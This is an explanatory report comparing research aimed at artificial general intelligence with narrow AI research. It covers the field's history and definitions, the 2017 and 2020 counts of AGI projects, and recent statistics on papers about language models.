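# Research aimed at artificial general intelligence and research on narrow AI: how much there is of each, and how large the effects of general AI could be

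## What separates general from narrow AI, and why did the field split?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do. For most of its history, researchers have built systems that handle one task or domain, such as playing chess or recognising faces. They call these systems narrow AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, as a person can.

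In 2017 Seth Baum, executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to list every AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) described AGI as the field's long-standing "grand dream". In the summary that the institute published with the paper, Baum wrote that most AI research and development was on narrow AI, that some was dedicated to AGI, and that if anyone built AGI its impacts "could be profound". It might help to solve the world's problems, or it might cause a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) repeated the statement almost word for word.

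The statement makes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that most research is narrow, which one can check by counting projects, people, papers or money. The second is that some research is dedicated to AGI, which is true if there is even one serious project. The third is that AGI would have profound impacts if somebody succeeded in building it, and Baum's "if" leaves open how likely that is.

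### Breadth and level

Fitzgerald and colleagues illustrate narrow AI with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could outperform him only at chess and perhaps at a few basic operations such as multiplication. For AGI, they borrow a definition from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in which a general system can pursue many goals and carry out many tasks in many different environments. They add that AGI is "not necessarily advanced". Generality requires some sophistication, but a system could be broad and still fairly poor at everything it does.

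Breadth and level of ability are therefore two separate scales. Musser illustrates this in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a Scientific American article of September 2026. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can do nothing else, while the first large language models (LLMs), trained chiefly to predict text, were barely articulate but had many uses. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* includes the example of AlphaFold, which only predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, but does so better than any human scientist.

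The main terms differ in where they fall on the two scales:

| Term | Breadth | Level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or one field | Any, from feeble to superhuman |
| General-purpose model | Many different tasks | Any |
| AGI, broad sense | A wide range of domains | Any above a modest minimum |
| AGI, strict sense | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Human or better |
| Human-level AI | Roughly what people can do | Comparable to people |
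| Superintelligence | Nearly all domains | Far above people |

A general-purpose model is one trained model that people can use for many different tasks, whether or not it counts as AGI; LLMs are the best-known kind. Human-level AI need not resemble a human mind. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that chess programs sometimes search by brute force where a human player would use intuition, and still play as well or better. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed a practical standard, the "employment test", which measures progress by the fraction of ordinary paid jobs that machines can do acceptably. He also reprints a 1965 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", an early name for superintelligence. Good reasoned that such a machine could design better machines, since designing machines is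 intellectual work. Writers now call that loop recursive self-improvement.

General reference works commonly use the strict sense of AGI. Wikipedia's article *Artificial general intelligence* requires a system to match or surpass people across virtually all cognitive tasks, and Wiktionary's *artificial general intelligence* also requires at least human capability. The surveys of 2017 and 2020 used the broad sense. This causes a problem for Baum's statement, because its first two claims sort research by breadth while the third depends heavily on level of ability. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, announcing the survey in its *November Newsletter*, explained the danger of AGI by its potential to outsmart humanity and gain control of the planet. A broad but barely articulate system could hardly do that. Fitzgerald and colleagues more or less concede the point. They expected human-level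 AI and superintelligence to be more likely to transform the world, and kept the term AGI partly because people in research and development use it far more.

LLMs make it even harder to sort research into general and narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, observes that developers train an LLM on one specific task, predicting the next word, just as they train a chess engine on chess. But to predict words well, the model has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world, and the resulting system has an open-ended range of uses. Whether research on text prediction counts as narrow or general could therefore depend on whether it is classified by the task or by the resulting system.

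### Great promises and two winters

The founders of AI had no separate word for general intelligence because it was their goal. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy and three colleagues asked for a two-month study by ten men. They started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to learn how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves.

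Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two other pioneers, soon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. They were speaking to an audience of military-minded operations researchers, according to *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, a history of American AI up to 1996 (Garvey, 2018). They added that machines would, in a "visible future", handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Their own attempt at generality, the General Problem Solver, treated every problem as turning one expression into another by permitted steps.

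The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for most of this work. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Garvey quotes, researchers promised the agency too much, delivered much less, and then felt they could not promise less in their next proposal, so they promised more. In the early 1970s the agency lost patience and cut contracts worth two million dollars a year to almost nothing. This was the first AI winter, the field's term for a collapse in funding and credibility.

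Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, led the move away from generality. He held that the key to intelligent machines was the specialised knowledge of human experts, and he promoted expert systems, programs that apply the rules a chemist or a doctor would use. These were useful and companies bought them, but McCarthy (1983), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle" because they were impressive inside their domain but difficult to extend beyond it. Nilsson tells how McCarthy once typed the details of an imaginary patient into MYCIN, a medical expert system. The patient was male and had undergone amniocentesis, a test that doctors perform during pregnancy. MYCIN processed the case without flagging an error because its rules did not include the fact that men do not get pregnant.

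AI had a second boom in the 1980s, with large government programmes in Japan, the United States and Europe, and then a second winter. Nilsson reports that DARPA's budget for basic AI and its Strategic Computing programme fell from $47 million to $31 million between 1987 and 1989, and that several AI companies closed. In the same years, though, Carnegie Mellon University received more money for speech understanding and self-driving vehicles, both of which had a definite task.

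Garvey, an outsider, warns that insiders wrote most histories of AI. Nilsson is an insider, with fifty years in the field by his own count. Yet both name exaggerated promises as the main cause, and Nilsson holds researchers like himself partly responsible.

### The turn to bounded problems

Nilsson writes that many researchers began to settle for more modest, achievable goals during the second winter. They did more work on "weak" AI, meant to help people with particular jobs, and less on "strong" AI, the older name for general AI. Many were content to add "bits of intelligence here and there" to databases, word processors and other ordinary software. Some stopped using the field's name. According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), researchers began calling their work "informatics" or "analytics" and moved towards the better-established methods of statistics.

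Researchers also changed how they judged success. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), an interview study of language technology researchers, includes some recollections of how the field worked earlier. DARPA had supplied "patient money" without asking for deliverables, and researchers demonstrated toy systems that were judged by how much they amazed the audience. The Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up, came out in 1993. One participant said "the climb started" once someone had reported a first score on it, which others could then try to beat.

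*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces this practice to DARPA's Common Task Framework, which replaced grand claims about general intelligence with concrete learning problems. A benchmark of this kind consists of a problem, a dataset, a metric and a leaderboard. In the MNIST benchmark, the problem is to identify handwritten digits. The dataset is a standard set of images, with one portion for training and another for evaluation. The metric is accuracy, the percentage of evaluation images that a program labels correctly, and a public leaderboard ranks the results. A funder can track progress from the leaderboard without trusting anybody's promises. Academic machine learning developed similarly. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how a graduate student, David Aha, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download, and how ranking algorithms by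 their results on shared data then became the core of the applied field for decades.

McCarthy thought this success had a drawback, and his account of it is probably the most exact description of the split from that time. *From Here to Human-Level AI* distinguishes two kinds of situation. In a bounded situation, a person decides beforehand which facts and phenomena matter, and the program works within those limits. What McCarthy calls the common-sense situation has no such limits. His example is an exam question that asks how to find the height of a building with a barometer. The examiner expects the student to compare the air pressure at the top and the bottom, but the student might also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. Nobody could list in advance all the knowledge that grading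 such answers might require. McCarthy wrote that almost all experimental AI, perhaps all of it, had stayed within bounded situations, and that a machine could reach human level only if it could decide for itself what was relevant.

On this view, narrow and general AI differ more in who defines the problem than in how many tasks the system can do. With a benchmark, the designers define the problem before the program starts.

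McCarthy spent years urging his colleagues to return to the original goal of human-level AI. In the abstract of a Stanford lecture, *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, he complained that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many to redefine AI in ways that sometimes ruled out human-level AI, and that this held back students in particular. In *The Logical Road to Human Level AI* (2005), he observed that no existing program could learn any branch of science from textbooks on the Web, and that most research had "much more limited goals". Nilsson had made a similar appeal in a 1995 article, "Eye on the Prize". He wanted systems that could learn to use specialised software tools as people do, alongside continued work on the tools themselves.

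Others thought the field was right to scale down its goals. Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017), in *Toward the Starting Line*, wanted AGI but attributed the successes of narrow AI, from image recognition to automated translation, to that decision. They thought that AGI required a conceptual leap nobody knew how to make, and that the theory of the day offered no obvious route to it.

Fitzgerald and colleagues briefly attribute the dominance of narrow AI to the technical difficulty of AGI and the practical appeal of narrower work. The history supports both reasons and adds a third, the loss of credibility with funders. None of these reasons concerns how much AGI would change the world. The small share of research devoted to AGI by 2017 is some evidence of how hard the problem looked to potential researchers, which bears on the chance of success, but it is almost no evidence of how large the effects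 would be.

### A name and a small community

Researchers who kept to the old goal needed a name to distinguish their work from what AI had come to mean. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to 1997, when, according to Wiktionary, Mark Gubrud used it in a discussion of fully automated military production and operations. It did not catch on then. A few years later, Goertzel asked friends for ideas for a book title, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed the same phrase. Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously", but he liked the other suggestions less, and he heard about Gubrud's article only some years after the book came out. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel (2011) explains why he preferred the term to alternatives such as "strong AI", while admitting that both "general" and "intelligence" are hard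 to define.

He did not take the name literally, and wrote in the same post that no real-world intelligence would ever be "totally general". The blog New Savanna (2022), which quotes the passage, concludes that AGI was an aspirational term and never referred to a specific technology or mechanism. This partly explains why people could later apply the term to systems its first users had not imagined.

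A small field grew up around the term, with its own society, a conference series and the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence. In the year of Baum's survey, Alpcan and colleagues, engineers and computer scientists at the University of Melbourne, wrote that only "a small set of idealists" still pursued AGI and that mainstream researchers regarded its few conferences and journals as niche. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people "thought you were a nutcase" if you so much as talked about building real thinking machines. Goertzel took one side in this dispute, but there are signs that the stigma lasted. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite a series of AI events sponsored by the Obama White House, around 2016, as a case in which policy circles avoided any association with AGI.

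Since then, the once marginal term has become central to the industry. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta have all named AGI as a goal, according to Wikipedia's article, and in September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser complains that the term's meaning has slipped. The pioneers used AGI to mean a broad system, and expected superintelligence to come later. Agüera y Arcas finds that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, and that others are asking whether a machine is conscious. Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. A company that says it is building AGI may therefore mean a broad system, a superhuman one or both, and anyone who wants to count AGI projects has to decide which to include.

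## How many projects were trying to build AGI in 2017 and 2020?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has counted AGI projects twice. Baum found 45 in 2017, and Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum found 72 in 2020. Earlier surveys, mostly by AI researchers, had compared the technical designs of a few noteworthy projects. The institute wanted a complete list, in terms that policymakers could use. Nearly all of the difference between its two totals comes from the way it searched, not from growth in the number of projects.

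### How the institute made its lists

Baum used only openly published information. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, he went through 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence, seven years of AGI conference proceedings and two online lists of projects. He also ran keyword searches on Google and Google Scholar, added projects he already knew, and followed up whatever else these sources mentioned. For the second survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues read the newer journal issues and conference proceedings and added Crunchbase, a company database; GitHub, a code-sharing site; and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They collected most of their data between June and September 2020 and searched only in English.

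To be listed, a project had to be working towards AGI, meaning that it either called itself an AGI project or did research to build something that people regard as AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also had to be active, meaning that it had published a visible update between 2015 and 2017 for the 2017 list, or between 2018 and 2020 for the 2020 list. A paper, a blog post or a change to a website was enough. The update did not have to show any progress, since the work might be going on in private. A project that publicly disbanded in 2019 therefore still counts as active in 2020.

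Fitzgerald and colleagues sorted everything they came across into five categories:

- active AGI projects, which make up the total of 72;
- inactive AGI projects, which had worked towards AGI between 2015 and 2017 but not since, and about which there was something new to record;
- other notable projects, 69 of them, including long-dead AGI projects, groups working on hardware or safety, and narrow AI groups at large technology companies;
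- other projects, 39 of them, which described themselves as working on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing so;
- projects not worth listing at all.

They then classified each AGI project by seven attributes: the type of institution, whether it shared its source code, any military connections, the countries involved, its stated goals, its engagement with AGI safety, and its size. This took a good deal of judgement. They counted only explicitly stated goals, so just three projects are classed as seeking profit, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Between the two surveys they changed 46 individual classifications. In 22 cases the project had changed, in 18 their method had changed, and in six they were correcting mistakes. They describe the result as "one take" on the field and invite readers to check the data.

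### What was on them

The table compares Baum's original list with the two lists that Fitzgerald and colleagues compiled in 2020, one for 2017 and one for 2020. All three columns use the 2020 classification. A few projects belong to two types of institution, so the rows for institution type add up to slightly more than the total.

| | 2017, as Baum found it | 2017, as recounted in 2020 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
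| **All projects** | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private corporation | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Public corporation | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety: dedicated efforts | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| Safety: acknowledges the issue | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| Safety: dismisses the issue | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety: no position found | 26 | 39 | 38 |
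| Small (about 5 people or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium (about 5 to 15) | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium (about 15 to 30) | 14 | 15 | 13 |
| Medium-large (about 30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large (about 50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

By 2020 more than half of the projects belonged at least partly to private companies. The United States led 32 of the 72, China five and the United Kingdom four. The figure of 37 countries includes every country with a formal partner institution, but only 23 countries led a project. The Human Brain Project, a European consortium, alone spanned 19 countries. Six of the nine projects with a Chinese lead or partner also involved the United States, and Fitzgerald and colleagues saw little sign of a contest between the two countries. They also found no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though their search of public sources would have missed a secret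 programme. Nine projects had military connections, mostly research grants.

Of the 72 projects, 30 either had dedicated safety efforts or at least acknowledged the issue. The share was somewhat higher among purely corporate projects (19 of 42) than among purely academic ones (5 of 13). Fitzgerald and colleagues could find no position on safety for 38 projects. They took this as a sign of widespread neglect, but allowed that some projects may have worked on safety without publishing anything about it.

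Nearly three quarters of the projects fell into the two smallest size bands, and the smallest project appeared to be one person's hobby. The four large ones were DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014; OpenAI in San Francisco; and Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, both started by Henry Markram in Lausanne. The two Lausanne projects aimed to simulate the brain on a computer. Fitzgerald and colleagues count a brain emulation, a working computer copy of a biological brain, as a kind of AGI because it would have general intelligence. If brain simulation is counted as neuroscience instead, only two large AGI projects remain.

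### Why the total rose from 45 to 72

In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 active projects that were missing from Baum's list. Of these, 24 had already been active in 2017. They also found BasicAI, a small project that had been active in 2017 and had since stopped. Adding these 25 to Baum's 45 gives 70 projects for 2017. By 2020, 13 of the 70 had become inactive and 15 others had begun:

70 − 13 + 15 = 72

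So the better search accounts for 25 of the apparent rise of 27, and real change for the other two. The sources of the 39 new entries also suggest that most of the rise came from better searching. Crunchbase supplied 14 of them, GitHub 11, and a reader one. Without these 26, the 2020 list would have had 33 surviving projects from Baum's list and 13 additions, for a total of 46, one more than in 2017.

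No search could have found all 25 in 2017, because six of them had no public presence then. They later launched websites that gave an earlier starting date or otherwise showed that work had already begun. The 2017 figure of 70 therefore includes projects that were hidden at the time, but the 2020 figure of 72 does not. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that about six more were hidden in 2020. If so, the true total for that year was nearer 78, and real growth was about eight projects in three years. This estimate extrapolates from a single observation, but even growth of eight is far below the apparent increase of 27.

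Not all the work of the 13 closed projects was lost either. Claes Strannegård's project Alice in Wonderland became inactive, but he moved to another project on the list, Animats. Microsoft bought the Montreal company Maluuba and dissolved it, and Microsoft's research group is also on the list. Stuart Shapiro's project at the State University of New York at Buffalo ended when its leaders retired. The number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15 over the period, mainly because their leaders left, according to Fitzgerald and colleagues. A field of small groups, each dependent on one professor, will lose projects this way even when interest in the subject is growing.

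The additions also changed what was known about the field less than their number suggests. Of the 39, 25 were small, 12 small-medium and two medium. Baum had already found every larger project, so the first survey was enough to show where most of the work was going on, though the second added a lot about who was working on AGI.

### Counting each project once

Both totals count each project once, whatever its size. ANSNA was a GitHub project by a research assistant at Temple University in Philadelphia, who wanted to combine ideas from his supervisor's system and several others. AGI Brain, in Iran, had no institutional backing and showed activity only in 2018 and 2019. DeepMind had well over a hundred times the staff of the smallest projects.

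The size bands allow a rough correction. If each of the 68 projects below the top band had been at the upper limit of its band, they would have had about 985 full-time people in total. The real number was probably much lower. The estimate is loose because Fitzgerald and colleagues also considered funding, publications and outside collaborators when they assigned sizes. The top band has no upper limit, so the survey gives no total for staff. Still, adding or removing 20 small projects would clearly have changed the amount of work on AGI less than a year of heavy hiring at DeepMind or OpenAI.

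The projects were also not fully separate. Goertzel led both OpenCog and SingularityNET, and SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was the parent of two others. Marcus Hutter, who led a theoretical project called AIXI in Australia, was on leave at DeepMind. Counting projects with the same leader or parent as one would give a lower total.

### The missing deep learning projects

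Fitzgerald and colleagues left out every project that did only deep learning (training artificial neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data) or related work, unless it explicitly said that it was trying to build AGI. This choice affected the totals more than any other. They made it because there was too much deep learning research to examine project by project, and including it would have made the other projects a small share of the total, leaving them with the "unremarkable finding" that a lot of such research was under way. They also noted that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all.

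Not every project on the list called itself an AGI project; it was enough that the work could become AGI or contribute to it. The list includes ACT-R, a theory of human cognition at Carnegie Mellon University with software for simulating it, whose website described academic research without mentioning wider effects. The rule was stricter for deep learning than for other methods. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded Google Brain, one of the world's leading deep learning groups, as "not sufficiently focused on AGI", even though its researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI. They included Uber's AI laboratory.

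Some other exclusions were close calls. The chief scientist of the software company Salesforce reportedly aspired to build AGI, but there was no sign that the company's AI project was doing so. The founders of Covariant, a robotics company, said they wanted "universal AI" for robots, and one of them spoke of building general AI for robotics. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought there was too little information to decide. They also looked carefully at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter, and found no AGI project at any of them, which they thought notable given how much money these companies had.

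Baum, one of the three, expressed doubts about deep learning in the same year. *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) reviews a book in which the sociologist Harry Collins argued that deep learning could never master human language. Collins used Google Translate to put phrases into other languages and back into English. The cricket expression "I field at short leg" came back intact from Hindi and Afrikaans, whose speakers play cricket, but came back from Chinese as "I'm on short legs". The program relied on patterns in past text, without any understanding of fielding, and Collins concluded that an AI would have to take part in human society to learn such things. Baum doubted that taking part in society was necessary but thought the argument about deep learning "probably correct". LLMs, which are deep learning systems, have since made that argument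 outdated.

That view was fairly common in 2020, and the stated reasons for the exclusion do not depend on it. Fitzgerald and colleagues acknowledged that if AGI could come from deep learning, the landscape of AGI research would look substantially different from the one they had described. Their total of 72 is therefore a reasonable count of the projects that recognisably aimed at AGI, but a poor guide to how much research might lead to it, because it mostly leaves out work on deep learning, the method that produced today's general-purpose models.

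### No total to compare them with

Neither survey measured how much AI research was narrow. Baum's statement that most AI research was narrow appears in the introduction, as background to the survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues give no total for AI research in their analysis, whether in projects, people, papers or money, and the published summary of Baum's survey has none either. A share can't be calculated without a total, so "most" was a judgement by people who knew the field.

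The 2020 report refers to "some" dedicated AGI research, while Fitzgerald and colleagues call the same 72 projects "a significant amount" in the summary on the institute's website. Either description fits, since the survey has nothing to compare the number with.

The first AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about the field, came out in the same month as Baum's survey. According to the trade site SupplyChainBrain, it gave totals of 18,664 AI papers for 2016 and 743 AI companies with venture capital in July 2017. The recount for 2017 includes 32 AGI projects at private companies, which would be about 4 per cent of 743. This percentage is not a reliable measure of AGI's share of AI companies, because some of the 32 may have had no venture capital, and the deep learning rule excluded many companies from the 32 that are still in the 743.

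The percentage of AI projects that were trying to build AGI depends mainly on what one counts as a project. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of AI projects on GitHub at 5.6 million, and the 72 AGI projects of 2020 would be about one in 78,000 of those. The two counts are from different years, and most of the GitHub projects are nothing like DeepMind, though the same is true of most of the 72.

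None of this makes Baum's judgement wrong, because even if he had overlooked several hundred small AGI projects, the thousands of AI papers published each year would have made it hard to argue that most research was dedicated to AGI. The large body of deep learning research with no declared purpose beyond improving benchmark results is harder to classify. The surveys counted almost none of it as AGI research, and the statement that most research was narrow counts it as narrow by default.

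### Stricter and looser criteria

The loosest test in use is whether an organisation mentions AGI. WSB-TV's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026) reports that the investment site The Motley Fool found 29 companies that had used AGI language in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission since 2023. A company may mention AGI in a filing without doing any research on it, so the count mainly reflects how far the term has spread.

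A slightly stricter test is whether a project says it is working on AGI. In 2020 this would have added 39 self-described projects with little activity, for a total of 111. Most of the 39 were small companies with profiles on Crunchbase or GitHub that used words such as "AGI" and "superintelligence". Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that some of them wanted to attract attention, and said AGI had apparently become a valuable brand. They required some evidence of work, which cut the total by more than a third.

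Pei Wang (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, uses stricter criteria for his list of representative AGI projects, which he last updated in February 2026. Wang leads one of the 72 projects, NARS at Temple University. He requires a project to aim clearly at AGI, be very active and have published ample technical detail. The last condition excludes many recent projects. He also leaves out AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, because it did not aim at AGI, whereas the institute counted DeepMind as a whole. He considers LLMs similar enough for ChatGPT to represent them all, so the most heavily funded line of research in the history of AI has one entry, as does ACT-R.

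Voss and Jovanović (2023) apply the strictest test in *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet*. They ask whether a piece of work is a clearly identified step in an overall, detailed plan for reaching AGI. In their view, very little AI research passes, and generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, does not. They say that only a tiny number of the tens of thousands of AI researchers work directly on AGI, but they give no count. They describe DeepMind as only "nominally" working on AGI, so at least one of the four large projects of 2020 would probably fail the test, as would OpenAI's work on LLMs.

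Voss and Jovanović argue that even sincere AGI projects drift into narrow AI work, which they call the "Narrow AI Trap". They say that funders and colleagues want quick results, and that the fastest way to raise a benchmark score is usually for the engineers to work out the solution themselves and build it into the program, so that the intelligence is the engineers' rather than the system's. If Voss and Jovanović are right, a project's stated aim is weak evidence of what its team does each day, and the total of 72 projects was too high.

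There are two reasons to be cautious about this test. Voss founded AGi3, another of the 72 projects, and the paper argues for his company's approach, cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind with its memory, reasoning and learning. The test also assumes that people can tell in advance what a sound plan for AGI looks like. Many LLM developers have relied on scaling, which means improving a model with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and had no step-by-step design for a mind. If such a team reached AGI, it would have done so without doing what Voss and Jovanović define as AGI research.

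One can avoid the question of intentions by counting the organisations that build general-purpose models. This count includes developers who never mention AGI and excludes most of the small projects of 2020, which had no such model. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a collection of data on the industry, attributes the most powerful AI systems in the world to "a handful" of companies and laboratories.

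In 2020, listing AGI projects by what they were building would have given quite a different result from listing them by their declared aim. The two lists are now more alike because several of the largest developers name AGI as their goal. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) notes that proposed rules for developers of general-purpose systems would also cover the AGI laboratories. OpenAI's original mission was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone. According to the website Keep the Future Human, OpenAI states in more recent documents that it will build AGI.

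A survey based only on the term "AGI" would miss Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of the largest AI developers in the world. According to Keep the Future Human, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means something that many people would call AGI. The institute's rule might include Anthropic, because it also covers research to build something that others regard as AGI, but somebody would have to judge whether Anthropic's work qualifies. There is no universally accepted definition of AGI to settle such cases, as Kahn observed in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says ‘We've achieved AGI’* (2026).

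Nobody appears to have repeated the count since 2020. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page still features the second survey, which lists 72 projects. A third survey would need a new rule for deep learning projects. The old rule worked because few of them said they were trying to build AGI, so the list was short enough for two or three people to check by hand.

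## How much of AI research, money and computing power goes to general systems now?

General-purpose models account for somewhere between a fifth and a half of AI activity, depending on whether one counts papers, investment or computing power. We can calculate these shares because the newer statistics include totals, unlike the 2017 and 2020 counts of AGI projects. But none of the newer statistics separates research aimed at AGI from everything else people do with general-purpose models.

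### Four activities that the statistics mix

Somebody who works on general-purpose models may be doing any of four things:

- building such a model as a step towards AGI, as OpenAI says it does;
- building one for another reason, for example to sell a chatbot, or to serve a language that the big commercial models handle badly;
- applying an existing model to a particular task, as a hospital does when it uses one to summarise patients' records;
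- studying models that already exist, for example to find out how they reach their answers or how often they get facts wrong.

Only the first activity is dedicated AGI research in the sense of the earlier surveys. The boundaries are blurred, because a company can move from the second activity to the first by changing its stated mission, and a method for compressing an LLM to run on cheaper chips is useful for all four.

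The usual measures each cover a different mix of activities. Papers are mostly about applying, improving and studying models. Investment goes to companies that build models and to companies that sell products made with them. Computing power is used partly for training and partly for answering users' questions, which is not research.

### Papers

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers that five leading AI conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2017 and 2025. ACL specialises in language and CVPR in computer vision, while ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS cover machine learning in general. Khanbayov and Kurban used a program to pick out the phrases that best matched each paper's content, based on its title and any keywords its authors supplied, and then counted the papers that had "language model" somewhere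 in those phrases.

| Year | All papers | With a language-model keyword | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | under 340 | under 4% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% |

The number of language-model papers rose steeply, but the number of other papers nearly doubled as well, from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,100 in 2025. Much of this other research isn't narrow AI. It includes work on robustness, the theory of learning, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Developers use reinforcement learning both to train programs for a single game and to improve LLMs. The other 81 per cent of papers is therefore not a measure of narrow AI's share.

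Counting keywords misses some relevant papers and includes some doubtful ones. It misses a paper on retrieval-augmented generation, in which an LLM looks up documents before it answers, if the words "language model" appear in neither the title nor the keywords. It can include papers on early language models, which predate LLMs and often did one job inside a larger system. It can also include a paper that uses a general-purpose LLM only for the narrow purpose of picking out drug names in medical records.

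The share depends heavily on which phrases are counted. The label "large language models" fits only about 1,296 of the papers from 2025, which is under 7 per cent of the total and roughly a third of the number with any language-model phrase. Diffusion models, the method behind many image generators, appear in 2,101 papers. Adding these would raise the share to 29 per cent if none overlapped with the language-model papers. However, a program that only makes images is hardly general in the way an LLM is.

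For *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a small LLM read the titles and abstracts of 168,331 papers from 77 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024 and decide which were related to LLMs. They didn't use keywords because they thought no fixed list could keep up with the subject. The LLM picked out 16,193 papers, of which 7,109 were from 2024. The shares for that year were 67 per cent at ACL, 23 per cent at ICLR, 21 per cent at NeurIPS, 20 per cent at ICML and 8 per cent at CVPR. Weighting these by the number of papers that Khanbayov and Kurban list for each conference gives about 27 per cent for the five together in 2024, well above the keyword count of 19 per cent for 2025.

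Most of the difference probably comes from ACL. Khanbayov and Kurban found the label "large language models" on 447 of the 4,547 ACL papers from 2025, about 10 per cent. It is very unlikely that the subject's share of the conference fell from two thirds to a tenth in one year. Researchers at a language conference may see little need to list language models among their keywords.

However, the LLM that sorted the papers included some that are only loosely related to LLMs. It selected about 200 papers on machine translation from EMNLP, another language conference, and a group on "Transformers in Computer Vision Tasks" from the robotics conference ICRA. LLMs use the transformer network design, but a vision system with the same design can be as narrow as any other. The true share at the five conferences in 2025 was probably above 19 per cent, and how far above depends on how loosely one defines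 a paper about LLMs.

Xia and colleagues also examined the topics of these papers. At ASE, a software engineering conference where 34 per cent of the papers in 2024 were about LLMs, the two most common LLM topics were generating code and repairing it. At ICML, the most common was making models smaller and more efficient. The share of papers about LLMs was 4 per cent at ICRA and close to zero at the main conferences on the theory of computation. AGI was not among the ten most common LLM topics at any of the nine conferences that Xia and colleagues examined in detail, though some authors may have AGI in mind without it showing in their topics.

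A third study, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found the same trend but did not calculate a share. It sorted 104,482 papers from 22 conferences into more than 300 topics by meaning. By 2025, reasoning, handling long texts, and training models to follow people's preferences were each the topic of more than 200 papers a year. Machine translation, once a leading topic in language research, had levelled off or begun to decline. General-purpose models can translate, so some people who used to build translation systems may now work on LLMs.

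Language researchers have also changed where they publish. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The share of their papers at general machine-learning venues such as NeurIPS and ICLR rose from about 4 per cent in 2015 to 31 per cent in 2025. The share at language-processing venues fell from nearly 80 per cent before 2021 to 63 per cent. Part of this shift reflects the rapid growth of the general conferences. When Jurgens compared each researcher's papers from 2015–2020 with those from 2021–2026, the share at general venues rose by 8.6 percentage points on average.

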